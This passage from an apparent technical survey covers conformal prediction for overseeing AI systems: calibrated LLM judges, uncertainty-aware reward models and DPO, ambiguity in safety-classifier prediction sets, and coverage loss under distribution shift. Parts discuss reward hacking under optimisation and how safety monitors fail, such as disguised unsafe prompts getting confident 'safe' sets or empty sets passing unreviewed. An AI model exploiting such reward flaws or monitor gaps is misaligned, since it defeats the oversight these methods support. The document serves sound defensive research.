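Li and colleagues compared the two-stage method with a single threshold applied to the same type of score. The results below are for TL;DR with ten responses per case, an 81 percent target and δ = 0.1. The judges are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025.

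| Judge | Agreement without abstention | Single threshold: acceptance rate | Single threshold: splits meeting the target | Two stages: acceptance rate | Two stages: splits meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 35% | 63.1% | 45% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52% | 50% | 72.6% | 64% | 95.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 56% | 76.4% | 70% | 96.8% |
| Cascade of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B | – | 63% | 68.3% | 81% | 94.2% |

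Li and colleagues blame the single threshold's failures on the weak link between confidence and agreement. But fixed-sequence testing is valid without that link, as explained earlier. Random variation in the test half of each split could explain part of the shortfall.

Some of the published figures also don't fit together. On HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, the single threshold with GPT-OSS-120B averaged 86 percent agreement, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across splits. It reportedly missed the 81 percent target in about 21 percent of splits, but with that average and standard deviation, at most about 8 percent of splits could miss it. On TL;DR, the two-stage method with the same judge accepted 70 percent of cases and was right on 89 percent of those, so it was right on 62 percent of all cases. Without abstention, the judge was right on only 58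 percent. Abstaining can't add right answers, so either the second stage changed some of the judge's choices, which the described method does not do, or one of the figures is wrong. The shortlist is sensible, but an overseer should compare it with a single threshold on their own data before relying on the reported gains.

### Intervals around a grade

Many judges grade responses, for example from 1 to 5, instead of choosing between them. A conformal method can turn such a grade into an interval that should contain the human grade. The simplest version uses the gap between the judge's grade and the human grade as the nonconformity score, sets the threshold q̂ as usual, and returns the judge's grade plus or minus q̂. Every interval then has the same width, so the width doesn't show which grades are less reliable.

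Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine methods that let the interval width vary, using the probabilities the judge gives to each possible grade. One test used SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that three people had graded on four qualities. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and a 90 percent target, one of the best methods had close to 90 percent coverage on all four. Its average interval was 0.69 points wide for consistency with the source text and 2.62 points wide for coherence. The scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so the average coherence interval rules out about a third of it.

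An interval can be narrow even when the judge is poor at telling good work from bad. For fluency, the intervals were only 0.92 points wide on average. GPT-4o mini's own grades differed from the human grades by about two points, and the interval midpoints differed by half a point. But the rank correlation with human grades rose only from 0.22 to 0.33. Calibration had removed a large, steady bias without making the judge much better at ranking summaries by fluency. The intervals were probably narrow because people gave most of the summaries similar fluency grades.

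Sheng and colleagues also adjusted the intervals so that they begin and end on possible grades. An average of three whole-number grades is always a multiple of a third, so an interval from 3.4 to 4.9 can widen to run from 3.33 to 5. Such adjustments raised coverage in nearly all of the tests, in one case from 86 to 96 percent.

Before this adjustment, many methods fell short of the target coverage on four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 examples each. Coverage was often near 85 percent and sometimes near 70. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the sets were too small for good calibration, but small calibration sets shouldn't lower the average coverage over many splits. A more likely cause is that these methods must first train a small model to predict the interval, and the threshold comes out too low if that training reuses calibration cases. Intervals that did reach the target were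 often about 3.5 points wide, which makes them almost useless to an overseer.

Several judges may give different grades to the same text. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) averages the endpoints of their intervals, giving more weight to judges that have been more reliable. The averaged interval has no guarantee of its own, so the method uses a second calibration set to measure how far human grades fall outside it, then widens it accordingly. By the usual rank argument, the final interval has at least 90 percent coverage, however poor the original intervals were.

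The theory gives an overseer a sound way to combine judges, but the reported experiments are not evidence that combining them beats using the best one. On CosmosQA, one of the reasoning sets, three judges together reached 74 percent coverage with one of the methods, far below what the second calibration should ensure. That is almost exactly the average of the judges' separate results (73.1, 76.5 and 72.7 percent), and most of the other combined figures are also close to such averages.

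### What can a guarantee for a reward model cover?

A judge's grade can be compared with a human grade. A reward model usually learns from comparisons, in which people say which of two responses they prefer but never give a reward. The standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards. A difference of 0 means an even split, and a difference of 0.85 means that 70 percent prefer A. Adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

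A conformal guarantee applies to the kind of label in the calibration set. If the labels are people's choices between A and B, the prediction set is {A}, {B} or {A, B}, and the guarantee is about whether that set contains the next person's choice. It doesn't show that the reward is right, or even that a "true" reward exists.

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes reward models that give upper and lower bounds on each response's reward. For example, if A's reward is between 1.0 and 2.0 and B's is between 0.5 and 1.2, the difference is between −0.2 and 1.5, and the share of people who prefer A is between 45 and 82 percent. Researchers can't check these bounds against true rewards, because no dataset contains them. Instead, they either use data in which people gave numerical ratings or infer rewards from people's choices.

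### Giving doubtful rewards less weight

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take the first route. Their reward model predicts quantiles that divide the range of possible ratings into slices of roughly equal predicted probability, such as ten slices of about 10 percent each. For each calibration case, they find the smallest number of neighbouring slices for which the narrowest block of that size contains the actual rating. They then use the usual conformal rule to choose one number for all new cases. If that number is nine, the interval for a new response is its narrowest block of nine neighbouring slices. The interval is wide when the predicted ratings are spread out.

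The intervals are meant to improve GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method. For each prompt, the language model generates a group of responses, and the reward model scores each one. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

One badly overrated response can distort the training signal for its whole group. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a short, useful reply scores 8 and a padded reply full of bold text scores 20. Because the group's average is 9, the useful reply has an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one has +1.66, so training would discourage the better reply.

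Pan and colleagues treat a wide interval as a sign of a noisy score. They estimate a noise variance for each response from the width of its interval. Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores gives a signal variance. Each advantage is then multiplied by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response).

With a signal variance of 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80 percent of its advantage, and one with a noise variance of 16 keeps 20 percent. The method shrinks advantages too much because it computes noise from the full interval width where a normal distribution calls for half, which overstates the noise variance by a factor of four. More importantly, the weight helps only if overrated responses have wide intervals, because a response with a high score and a narrow interval keeps its influence even if the score is wrong.

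Pan and colleagues tested whether scores with narrow intervals are more accurate. For each of three datasets, they kept the least uncertain half of the test responses and calculated R², the share of the variation in ratings that the reward model explains.

| Dataset | Random half | Best alternative | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
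| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The method identified the more predictable half well, but only slightly better than the best alternative. These figures come from existing responses, and the experiments did not include training a language model with the adjusted advantages. They therefore did not test the claim that the method reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving good responses.

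### From choices back to rewards

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses observed choices to infer the unobserved quantities behind them. It builds on *Beyond Prediction* (2026), which gives a general method for covering unobserved quantities, provided that a model correctly links them to observed data. *LatentCP-DPO* uses the Bradley-Terry model, or an extension of it for rankings, as that link.

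They apply the method to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the reward of a response depends on how much more likely the trained model is than the original model to write it. The new procedure has four steps.

1. Train a first version of the model on some of the labelled comparisons.
2. Use the rest to calibrate prediction sets for people's choices, with an error rate γ.
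3. For each new pair of responses, keep every reward difference that gives a probability of at least 1 − γ/α that a person's choice falls in the prediction set.
4. Train the final model on pairs without labels. For each pair, use the reward difference from step 3 under which the model's own preferences fit people's choices worst.

In one experiment, γ was 0.04 and α was 0.30, so γ/α was 13.3 percent. If the prediction set is {A}, step 3 keeps the reward differences under which at least 86.7 percent of people prefer A. If the set is {A, B}, step 3 keeps every reward difference, because the set contains both possible choices.

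If the true reward difference was dropped, a person's choice has more than a 13.3 percent chance of falling outside the prediction set. At most 4 percent of all choices fall outside, so the true difference was dropped for at most 4/13.3, or 30 percent, of pairs. This gives the guarantee that the sets contain the true difference at least 70 percent of the time.

This guarantee depends heavily on the Bradley-Terry model. Liu and colleagues prove that if the model's probabilities are wrong by Δ on average, the error rate can rise to α(1 + Δ/γ). With the settings above, an average error of 4 percentage points doubles the limit on the error rate from 30 to 60 percent, which lowers guaranteed coverage to 40 percent.

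When there are two responses, A and B, ordinary DPO rewards the model for making its preference for the chosen one ever stronger. With the new method, the optimum is an 86.7 percent preference for A if the prediction set is {A}, and an even split if it is {A, B}. Pairs with unclear choices therefore train the model towards having no preference.

This caution biases the training target, which is 86.7 percent even if 95 percent of people really prefer A. Liu and colleagues prove that more unlabelled data can't always remove this kind of bias. In their simulation, the gap between the trained model and the best possible one shrank as unlabelled data increased, then levelled off above zero.

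The measured benefits are small. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Nectar, a dataset with several ranked responses to each prompt. Six responses can be ranked in 720 ways. The final model's prediction sets contained on average 2.8 percent fewer rankings than those of ordinary DPO at the same target coverage. The model picked the preferred response in a pair 66.6 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for ordinary DPO. Its sets were about 2.8 percent smaller than those from an adapted version of *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to give unreliable answers less weight in training.

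On HelpSteer2, a set of human comparisons, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters was right on 59.7 percent of 1,200 test pairs, compared with 58.4 percent for ordinary DPO. The difference, averaged over three training runs, is about 16 pairs and could easily be due to chance. At a 90 percent coverage target, the average prediction set contained 1.66 of the two possible choices for both methods, so about two thirds of the sets were {A, B}. A model this weak marks most pairs as unclear, including many on which people would probably agree.

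### Training moves the outputs away from the calibration data

Intervals calibrated on ordinary responses can miss the human rating more often when a system picks responses for their high scores. Suppose an overseer's intervals contain the human rating for 90 percent of ordinary responses, but 1 percent of responses exploit a flaw in the reward model, get the highest scores, and have intervals that miss the human rating. If a developer generates 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response has a 63 percent chance of exploiting the flaw. The intervals then contain the human rating for at most 37 percent of the responses kept.

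Training against the reward model makes such responses more common. Each round moves the language model's outputs further from the ones that people rated, so the calibration cases and the new cases are no longer exchangeable.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a distribution shift and retrains the reward model as the language model changes. A rated response that has become twice as likely counts twice as much in retraining. The method improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but it corrects the scores without giving them an error rate. The developer must also know how likely the original model was to write each rated response. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) proposes a conformal method for this kind of shift, which developers can limit because they cause it themselves.

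Neither training method above solves the problem. Pan and colleagues calibrate once, on data like the reward model's training data, and acknowledge that a severe shift during training could make the intervals unreliable. They hope that unfamiliar responses will get wide intervals, but the same reward model predicts both the score and the width, so both can be wrong. Training also favours any response with a high score and a narrow interval.

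Liu and colleagues avoid the shift during training because their method learns from a fixed collection of responses and never scores new ones from the model. Their coverage guarantee applies only to that collection, not to what the model writes afterwards. Their bound on the final model's performance also weakens if the preference data poorly represent the responses a good model would write. They leave training on the model's own new responses to future work.

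The evidence for judges is a little better but not conclusive. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on replies from some chatbots and tested it on replies from others, and the cascade still met its target in more than 90 percent of splits. However, nobody had trained those chatbots to score well with that judge. An overseer who uses a judge or reward model in training needs new human labels on the trained model's outputs, including the highest-scoring ones, before trusting the old threshold.

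## When does a prediction set honestly report an ambiguous case?

A set with both labels doesn't by itself show that a response is ambiguous, because a weak classifier returns {safe, unsafe} for many responses that people would find easy to label. Suppose a safety classifier returns that set for three responses. The first explains how to pick a lock, and experienced moderators are evenly split on whether the policy allows it. The second is a recipe in Welsh, which any Welsh speaker would call safe, but the classifier's training data contained almost no Welsh. The third is a plain threat, to which the classifier gives a 0.9 probability of being unsafe. "Safe" stays in the threat's set because the overseer wants an error rate of 1 percent, which puts the threshold q̂ at 0.95 and keeps any label with a probability of at least 0.05.

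Statisticians call the moderators' split aleatoric uncertainty and the classifier's trouble with Welsh epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the process that generates the data, which more data can't reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about that process, which more data can in principle reduce. The threat involves little of either, and its set would shrink to {unsafe} if the overseer tolerated more errors.

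Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only while the process that produces the labels stays the same, according to *Summer school 2026 Imperfect and uncertain labels* (2026), a course at the Technical University of Denmark. More informative inputs or more careful annotators can reduce it. In Ray's pairs of identical tool calls, for example, nobody could tell from the call alone whether the user had authorised it, but knowing where the instruction came from settled the question. The image search system in *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) gets more information by asking the user a question, instead of guessing, when the set of candidate images is large.

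### An empty set is not a safe verdict

The response from the start of the report, which has a 0.6 probability of being unsafe, gets both labels at a threshold of 0.65 and an empty set at 0.30. Only the threshold differs, and it depends on the classifier's accuracy on other cases and the overseer's choice of α. An overseer should therefore treat either output as a sign that the case is unclear.

Software that raises an alarm only when the set contains "unsafe" lets through every response with an empty set. Suppose that at α = 0.1, 70 of 1,000 responses get an empty set and the rest get a single label. An empty set always misses the true label, so these 70 make up most of the roughly 100 misses that the guarantee allows. That leaves about 30 wrong labels among the other 930, or 3.2 percent. The system works well if people review the 70, but if the software treats them as safe and 40 are unsafe,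 all 40 reach users.

Some methods remove empty sets. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, replace each one with the label that has the highest p-value. This cannot lower coverage, but they acknowledge that it also removes a warning, and they suggest reporting the highest p-value separately. One of their experiments used set size to distinguish a classifier's usual images from those of another dataset. The AUROC was 0.83 at a 1 percent error rate, but exactly 0.5, no better than chance, at 10 percent. This was probably because the classifier was accurate enough that no set contained more than one label, so filling the empty ones made all the sets the same size.

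The meaning of an empty set also depends on the nonconformity score. If the score is one minus the label's predicted probability, a two-label classifier returns an empty set only when its probabilities are close to even. Gammerman and colleagues' "possibility", by contrast, was low when a case looked unusual under both labels. A classifier that uses the probability score can assign 0.99 to one label for a strange prompt and return a one-label set, so an overseer can't rely on empty sets to catch unfamiliar prompts.

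### What does the size of a set measure?

Disagreement among people does force sets to be larger. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) gives a lower limit on the average set size, counting an empty set as having one label. For two labels, independent cases and α below 0.5, the limit is

average set size ≥ exp(H(Y|X) − h(α)),

or 1 if that is larger. H(Y|X) is the average entropy of the labels that people would give to a case, which is 0 if they all agree and 0.69 if they split evenly. The other term is h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α).

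If people split 80 to 20 on every case and α = 0.1, the lower limit on average set size is 1.19, so at least 19 percent of the sets contain both labels. The actual share must be at least half, because a one-label set matches a person's label at most 80 percent of the time and coverage has to reach 90 percent.

A two-label set doesn't necessarily mean that a case is ambiguous. A classifier that is right on 80 percent of cases where everyone agrees on the label could reach 90 percent coverage on them by returning both labels for a random half. Those two-label sets would carry no information about which cases are hard. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) points out that a method could also reach its target by always returning five labels.

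The link between set size and human disagreement has been weak in tests. Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, used eight neural networks and three conformal methods to compare the size of each set with the number of different labels that annotators had given the same case. Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, describe those correlations as very weak to weak.

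Walls and colleagues ran a related test on 1,256 images of galaxies. They compared set sizes with the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each of its weights. The correlation was again weak. They had added a third type of galaxy to the usual two partly because a set drawn from two labels could show only no uncertainty or complete uncertainty. A safe/unsafe classifier has the same limitation.

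A small set can also hide a mistake. Suppose someone writes an unsafe prompt to look harmless, and the classifier gives "safe" a probability of 0.98. The label "unsafe" then has a nonconformity score of 0.98, which is above any ordinary threshold, so the prediction set is {safe}. This doesn't break the guarantee, which at α = 0.1 allows 10 percent of sets to miss the true label. If the classifier makes such confident mistakes on 3 percent of cases, the threshold can stay low and none of them gets a second label. If it makes them on 12 percent of cases, calibration has to raise the threshold to about 0.98, and many clear cases get both labels too.

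Coverage also varies with set size when there are many labels. *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) tested a widely used conformal method on ImageNet with a 90 percent coverage target. Sets with more than 100 labels contained the true one about 97 percent of the time, which made up for lower coverage among the smaller sets. The images with the smallest sets, which were the easiest for the classifier, therefore had less than the stated 90 percent coverage.

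### Can an overseer tell ignorance from disagreement?

A single score can't separate uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose two versions of a classifier fit the training data equally well. If both give a response a 0.6 probability of being unsafe, its label is uncertain under either version. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but more data could show which version is right. Split conformal prediction applied to the average returns the same set in both cases.

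In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect the difference using full conformal prediction, the original version of the method, which refits the model for each candidate label. They measure how much a label's probability rises when the refit includes the new case with that label, and call this rise formability.

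If both versions give 0.6, adding the response with the label "unsafe" favours neither of them, so the average stays at 0.6. If they give 0.9 and 0.3, the first version becomes three times as plausible as the second. The average rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, so formability is 0.15. Zargarbashi and colleagues prove that in a Bayesian model

variance between versions = probability before the refit × formability.

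Here the product is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, which equals the variance of 0.9 and 0.3. If a label's probability is easy to raise, the model had little evidence about that label.

Formability also partly explains why full and split conformal prediction return sets of different sizes, and why the difference shrinks as the amount of data grows. But Zargarbashi and colleagues found that this size difference is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, because a set shows only whether each label passed the threshold. Formability detected errors about as well as the best existing measures on many image and graph datasets. For small language models, they replaced the refit with a single training step, but left open how to get a clear signal.

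Chau and colleagues try another way to recover what the threshold discards. They keep every label's p-value and call the full set of p-values the conformal profile. The response from the start of the report had p-values of 0.26 for "unsafe" and 0.15 for "safe". Suppose a second response has 0.35 and 0.11. At α = 0.1, both responses get prediction sets containing both labels, but the second response's p-value for "safe" is closer to the threshold.

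They then turn the profile into a credal set, a family of probability distributions compatible with the evidence. With two labels, they raise the larger p-value to 1 and use the smaller one as an upper limit on the probability of its label. For the first response, the credal set contains every distribution that gives "safe" a probability of at most 0.15, and for the second the limit is 0.11.

With many labels, the profile ranks cases better than set size. On ImageNetV2, Chau and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over a range of rejection rates. This average was 88.1 percent for one summary of the profile and 87.1 percent for the best set size. With other nonconformity scores, however, the classifier's highest probability did better than every summary they tried.

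The uncertainty measures from Chau and colleagues do not improve how a safe/unsafe classifier ranks cases. With two labels, their main summaries all reduce to the smaller p-value. With the usual score and one threshold for both labels, that p-value ranks cases in the same order as the classifier's own probability, apart from ties. Chau and colleagues also state that their measures reflect total uncertainty and do not separate its aleatoric and epistemic parts.

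A classifier has to supply more than one probability toRecognizably separate ambiguous cases from those where it lacks information. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a credal set that the classifier provides, for example by combining the predictions of several models. A narrow range of probabilities around 0.6 then indicates that the response's label is inherently uncertain, while a range from 0.25 to 0.95 indicates that the models lack information.

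Their method looks for the smallest set that reaches the target under every distribution in the range. If the probability of "unsafe" is between 0.80 and 0.85, the set {unsafe} may be right only 80 percent of the time. To reach 90 percent, the method adds "safe" at random half the time. If the range is 0.50 to 0.85, it adds "safe" 80 percent of the time, so two-label sets become more common as ignorance grows. One drawback for an overseer is that the same response can get {unsafe} on one run and both labels on the next.

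This guarantee applies to each individual case, which Vovk showed is impossible without assumptions. It assumes that the range contains the true probability. When that is doubtful, Javanmardi and colleagues calibrate on cases whose label distribution they know, which in practice means asking many people to label each case. Caprio et al. (2025) build credal sets with conformal methods in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* and report that these sets separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

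### What a majority vote throws away

Even when several people label a case, most datasets record only one label, usually the majority vote. Suppose ten people label each of 99 calibration cases. They are unanimous on 69 cases and split six to four on the other 30. The classifier gives the majority label a probability of 0.95 on the unanimous cases and 0.70 on the split ones.

If the overseer calibrates on majority votes, the scores are 0.05 and 0.30, and the threshold at α = 0.1 is 0.30. Every set for a similar new case then contains only the majority label. These sets cover the majority vote 100 percent of the time, but they contain a randomly chosen annotator's label only about 88 percent of the time. They also don't distinguish the 30 percent of cases that divide annotators from the rest.

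Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, address this with Monte Carlo conformal prediction.

1. For each calibration case, draw several labels at random in proportion to the annotators' answers. A case that split six to four gets the majority label in about six of ten draws.
2. Compute the nonconformity score of every drawn label.
3. Set the threshold from all these scores together, using a slightly adjusted rank.
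4. Build the prediction sets for new cases as usual.

In the example, about 12 percent of the drawn labels are minority labels, which have a score of 0.70. That is more than the 10 percent the overseer tolerates, so the threshold rises to 0.70. New cases like the split ones now get both labels, and those like the unanimous ones still get one. If only one label were drawn per case, there would be about an 18 percent chance that too few minority labels come up and the threshold stays at 0.30. Ten draws per case reduce that chance to below 0.1 percent.

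Drawing more than one label per case weakens the formal guarantee. With one draw per case, coverage of the annotators' labels is at least 1 − α. Extra draws repeat cases in the calibration set, so it is no longer exchangeable with the new case. The proof then relies on averaging p-values, which guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80 percent at α = 0.1. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, coverage still stayed close to 1 − α.

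An overseer who needs the stronger guarantee has several ways to get it. Stutz and colleagues use further calibration cases to correct the averaged p-values, which brings the guarantee close to 1 − α. Walls and colleagues use the largest p-value instead of the average, which is equivalent to merging the sets from all the draws into one larger set. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces p-values with e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 when the candidate label is correct. Averaging several e-values preserves this property, so the full 1 − α guarantee still holds.

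Stutz and colleagues' main test used 1,949 cases of skin disease with 419 possible conditions. Each dermatologist ranked the conditions they found plausible, and a formula turned the rankings into weights. With a 73 percent target, calibrating on the top-weighted condition gave sets that contained only 62 percent of the dermatologists' weight on average. Some sets left out melanoma although dermatologists had listed it. Monte Carlo calibration reached the target, and the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions.

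The larger sets were needed to reflect the experts' opinions, but they still don't reflect every disagreement. Coverage is an average across cases, so a case that split people six to four can still get the set {unsafe} if other cases make up for it. The method also takes the annotators' answers as they are, and a different group of annotators would give a different threshold.

### Disagreement among content moderators

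Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, tested whether two-label sets find the comments that people disagree about. They trained a small language model on online comments, each labelled by at least ten people, and calibrated it on majority votes. Their measure of disagreement is

d = 1 − 2 · |a − 0.5|,

where a is the share of annotators who called the comment toxic. A six-to-four split gives 0.8 and a nine-to-one split gives 0.2.

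At a 90 percent target, the classifier's preferred label was wrong for about 41 percent of the comments with two-label sets, so these sets were good at finding comments the classifier couldn't label reliably. But their correlation with disagreement was only 0.28, explaining about 8 percent of the variation, and it fell to 0.24 with a separate threshold for each label. Two-label sets also caught at most about 45 percent of the comments that counted as ambiguous.

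Villate-Castillo and colleagues therefore added a direct estimate of disagreement, with its own conformal interval. A comment goes to a moderator if its prediction set contains both labels or if the upper end of the interval exceeds a limit that the moderator chooses. The correlation between this second signal and actual disagreement was about 0.46, which accounts for 21 percent of the variation. It was still a rough filter, since catching 85 percent of the ambiguous comments meant also flagging about 56 percent of the others. Training one model for both tasks, the paper's main proposal, changed these figures very little.

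The labels may explain part of the weakness. If a comment divides the public evenly, ten randomly chosen people will still split seven to three or more unevenly about 34 percent of the time. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite advice to use at least 12 to 15 annotators per comment. They also warn that disagreement can come from careless work or missing context, so a high value of d doesn't always mean that informed people hold different views. Jung and colleagues found a similarly partial link between abstention and human disagreement, since their simulated annotators abstained on many pairs on which people largely agreed.

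### Testing whether two labels mean ambiguity

An overseer can fairly call a two-label set a report of ambiguity if five conditions hold, each of which can fail while the others hold.

1. The calibration labels reflect individual opinions. To test this, the overseer draws one annotator's label at random for each held-out case and checks that coverage of those labels reaches the target.
2. The annotators were free to disagree and had the context they needed. Several of the astronomers in Walls and colleagues' study said that they chose one particular type whenever an image was too blurred to decide, which makes unclear cases look unanimous. Moderators who label every doubtful response "unsafe" would have the same effect. The overseer can ask them to record doubt separately from the label, and can have some cases labelled again with more context.
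3. The second label doesn't come from a strict error rate. The threat with a score of 0.9 would lose its "safe" label at a more ordinary α. Recomputing the sets at two or three error rates takes almost no effort.
4. More knowledge would not settle the case. The overseer can train several versions of the classifier on different samples of the data, or run a stronger one. Scores that stay near 0.6 point to ambiguity, and scores that range from 0.25 to 0.95 point to ignorance. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence, because they may all lack the same kind of data.
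5. People disagree more about cases with two-label sets than about cases with one-label sets. Testing this takes new labels for a random sample of both kinds.

For the last test, suppose an overseer collects labels from 15 people for each of 200 responses, 100 with two-label sets and 100 with one-label sets. At least four people disagree with the majority on 45 of the responses with two-label sets and 12 of those with one-label sets. Set size therefore gives some information about disagreement, but 55 of the 100 two-label sets are for responses on which at least 12 of the 15 people agree.

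The sample of one-label sets matters just as much. If 200 of every 1,000 responses get two labels, these rates imply about 90 disputed responses among the 200 and about 96 among the other 800. An overseer who assumed that only responses with two labels were disputed would miss more than half of the disputed responses.

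## Where do the guarantees break when the inputs change?

Suppose an overseer calibrates a safety classifier for 90 percent coverage, and a month later a tenth of the traffic is of a kind absent from the calibration set. If the prediction sets always miss the true label on this new traffic, overall coverage falls to 0.9 × 90 percent, or 81 percent.

An overseer who labels 200 recent cases would then find about 162 sets that contain the true label, instead of the 180 expected at 90 percent coverage. Chance rarely produces a gap that large. But if the new kind makes up only 2 percent of traffic, overall coverage is 88.2 percent and the expected count is about 176, which is well within ordinary variation even though coverage on the new traffic is still zero.

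### Where the proof fails

The proof of coverage uses exchangeability in only one step, which treats the new case's score as equally likely to have any rank. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) isolates this step. If the 99 calibration scores and the new score are pooled without labels and the cases are exchangeable, each of the 100 scores has a 1 in 100 chance of being the new one. If new prompts are harder for the classifier, the new score is more likely to be among the highest, so it exceeds the threshold more than 10 percent of the time.

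If new cases are easier than the calibration cases, coverage instead rises above 90 percent, and more sets contain both labels than necessary. Without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will rise or fall, as Barber, Candès and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022).

### What can change

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given input stays the same. For example, users might start writing in Welsh or pasting in much longer documents.

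The proportions of the labels can also change, which is called label shift. Suppose that 10 percent of responses are unsafe, and that the sets contain the true label for 94 percent of safe responses and 54 percent of unsafe ones. Coverage is then 90 percent. If the unsafe share rises to 30 percent, coverage falls to 82 percent, even though coverage for each label is unchanged. Using a separate threshold for each label avoids this problem, because neither threshold depends on how common its label is.

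A change in the labelling standard, or concept shift, is harder to notice. If a company decides that lock-picking instructions are now unsafe, the prompts and prediction sets look the same as before, but some of the sets no longer contain the correct label. The company can detect this only by checking the sets against labels made under the new policy.

Replacing the monitored model can cause several of these changes at once. The new chatbot might write longer answers and give unsafe ones less often, while the monitor's calibration set still consists of the old chatbot's responses. Training against a reward model has a similar but more gradual effect. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses a version of covariate shift in which the new inputs depend on the earlier data, as can happen when a developer uses labelled cases to decide what the next model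 should do.

An adversary chooses inputs because the classifier gets them wrong. The rewritten prompts that lowered accuracy in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* kept the original task and changed only how it was expressed. This formally resembles covariate shift, but an overseer can't count on the new distribution lasting, because the adversary can change the prompts again after a repair.

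### How much coverage can be lost?

The loss depends on how far apart the old and new distributions are. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the opening example it is 0.1, because the probability of the new traffic rose from 0 to 0.1.

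*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that coverage can fall by at most this distance if the calibration cases all come from one distribution and the new case comes independently from another. In the opening example, the bound guarantees 80 percent coverage, close to the actual 81 percent.

Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound, which also allows the calibration cases to differ from each other or to be dependent:

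loss of coverage ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ).

Here Z is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is Z with case i and the new case swapped. The distance d is total variation, and wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the overseer gives to case i before seeing the data. Ordinary conformal prediction sets every weight to 1. If the cases are independent, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. In the opening example this expression equals 0.19, so the coverage bound guarantees only about 71 percent coverage.

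The weights let an overseer rely more on recent cases. Suppose there are 1,000 independent calibration cases. Half date from before a change and are at a distance of 0.2 from current traffic, while the other half match it. With equal weights, the bound allows a coverage loss of 18 percentage points. Giving the old cases a weight of 0.1 reduces this to about 3 points, but the threshold then effectively rests on fewer cases, which often makes the sets larger. If all the weights are zero, no coverage is lost, but every set contains both labels.

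Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor with each step into the past. To choose them, the overseer needs only a rough idea of how the data drift. If nothing has changed, fixed weights like these keep the full coverage guarantee.

An overseer usually can't calculate the bound, because estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing the two distributions. Barber and colleagues show that the bound still holds when the distance compares nonconformity scores instead of whole prompts, which can make it much smaller. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which generally gives tighter bounds. But computing nonconformity scores for new cases requires their true labels, and an overseer who has those labels can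 measure coverage directly.

The bounds are more useful for planning. If an overseer is confident that at most 5 percent of traffic will be of a new kind and the rest will be unchanged, overall coverage should stay at 85 percent or more. The bounds don't guarantee any level of coverage on the new 5 percent.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the inputs have changed, the overseer may be able to restore the guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. The weight depends on the density ratio,

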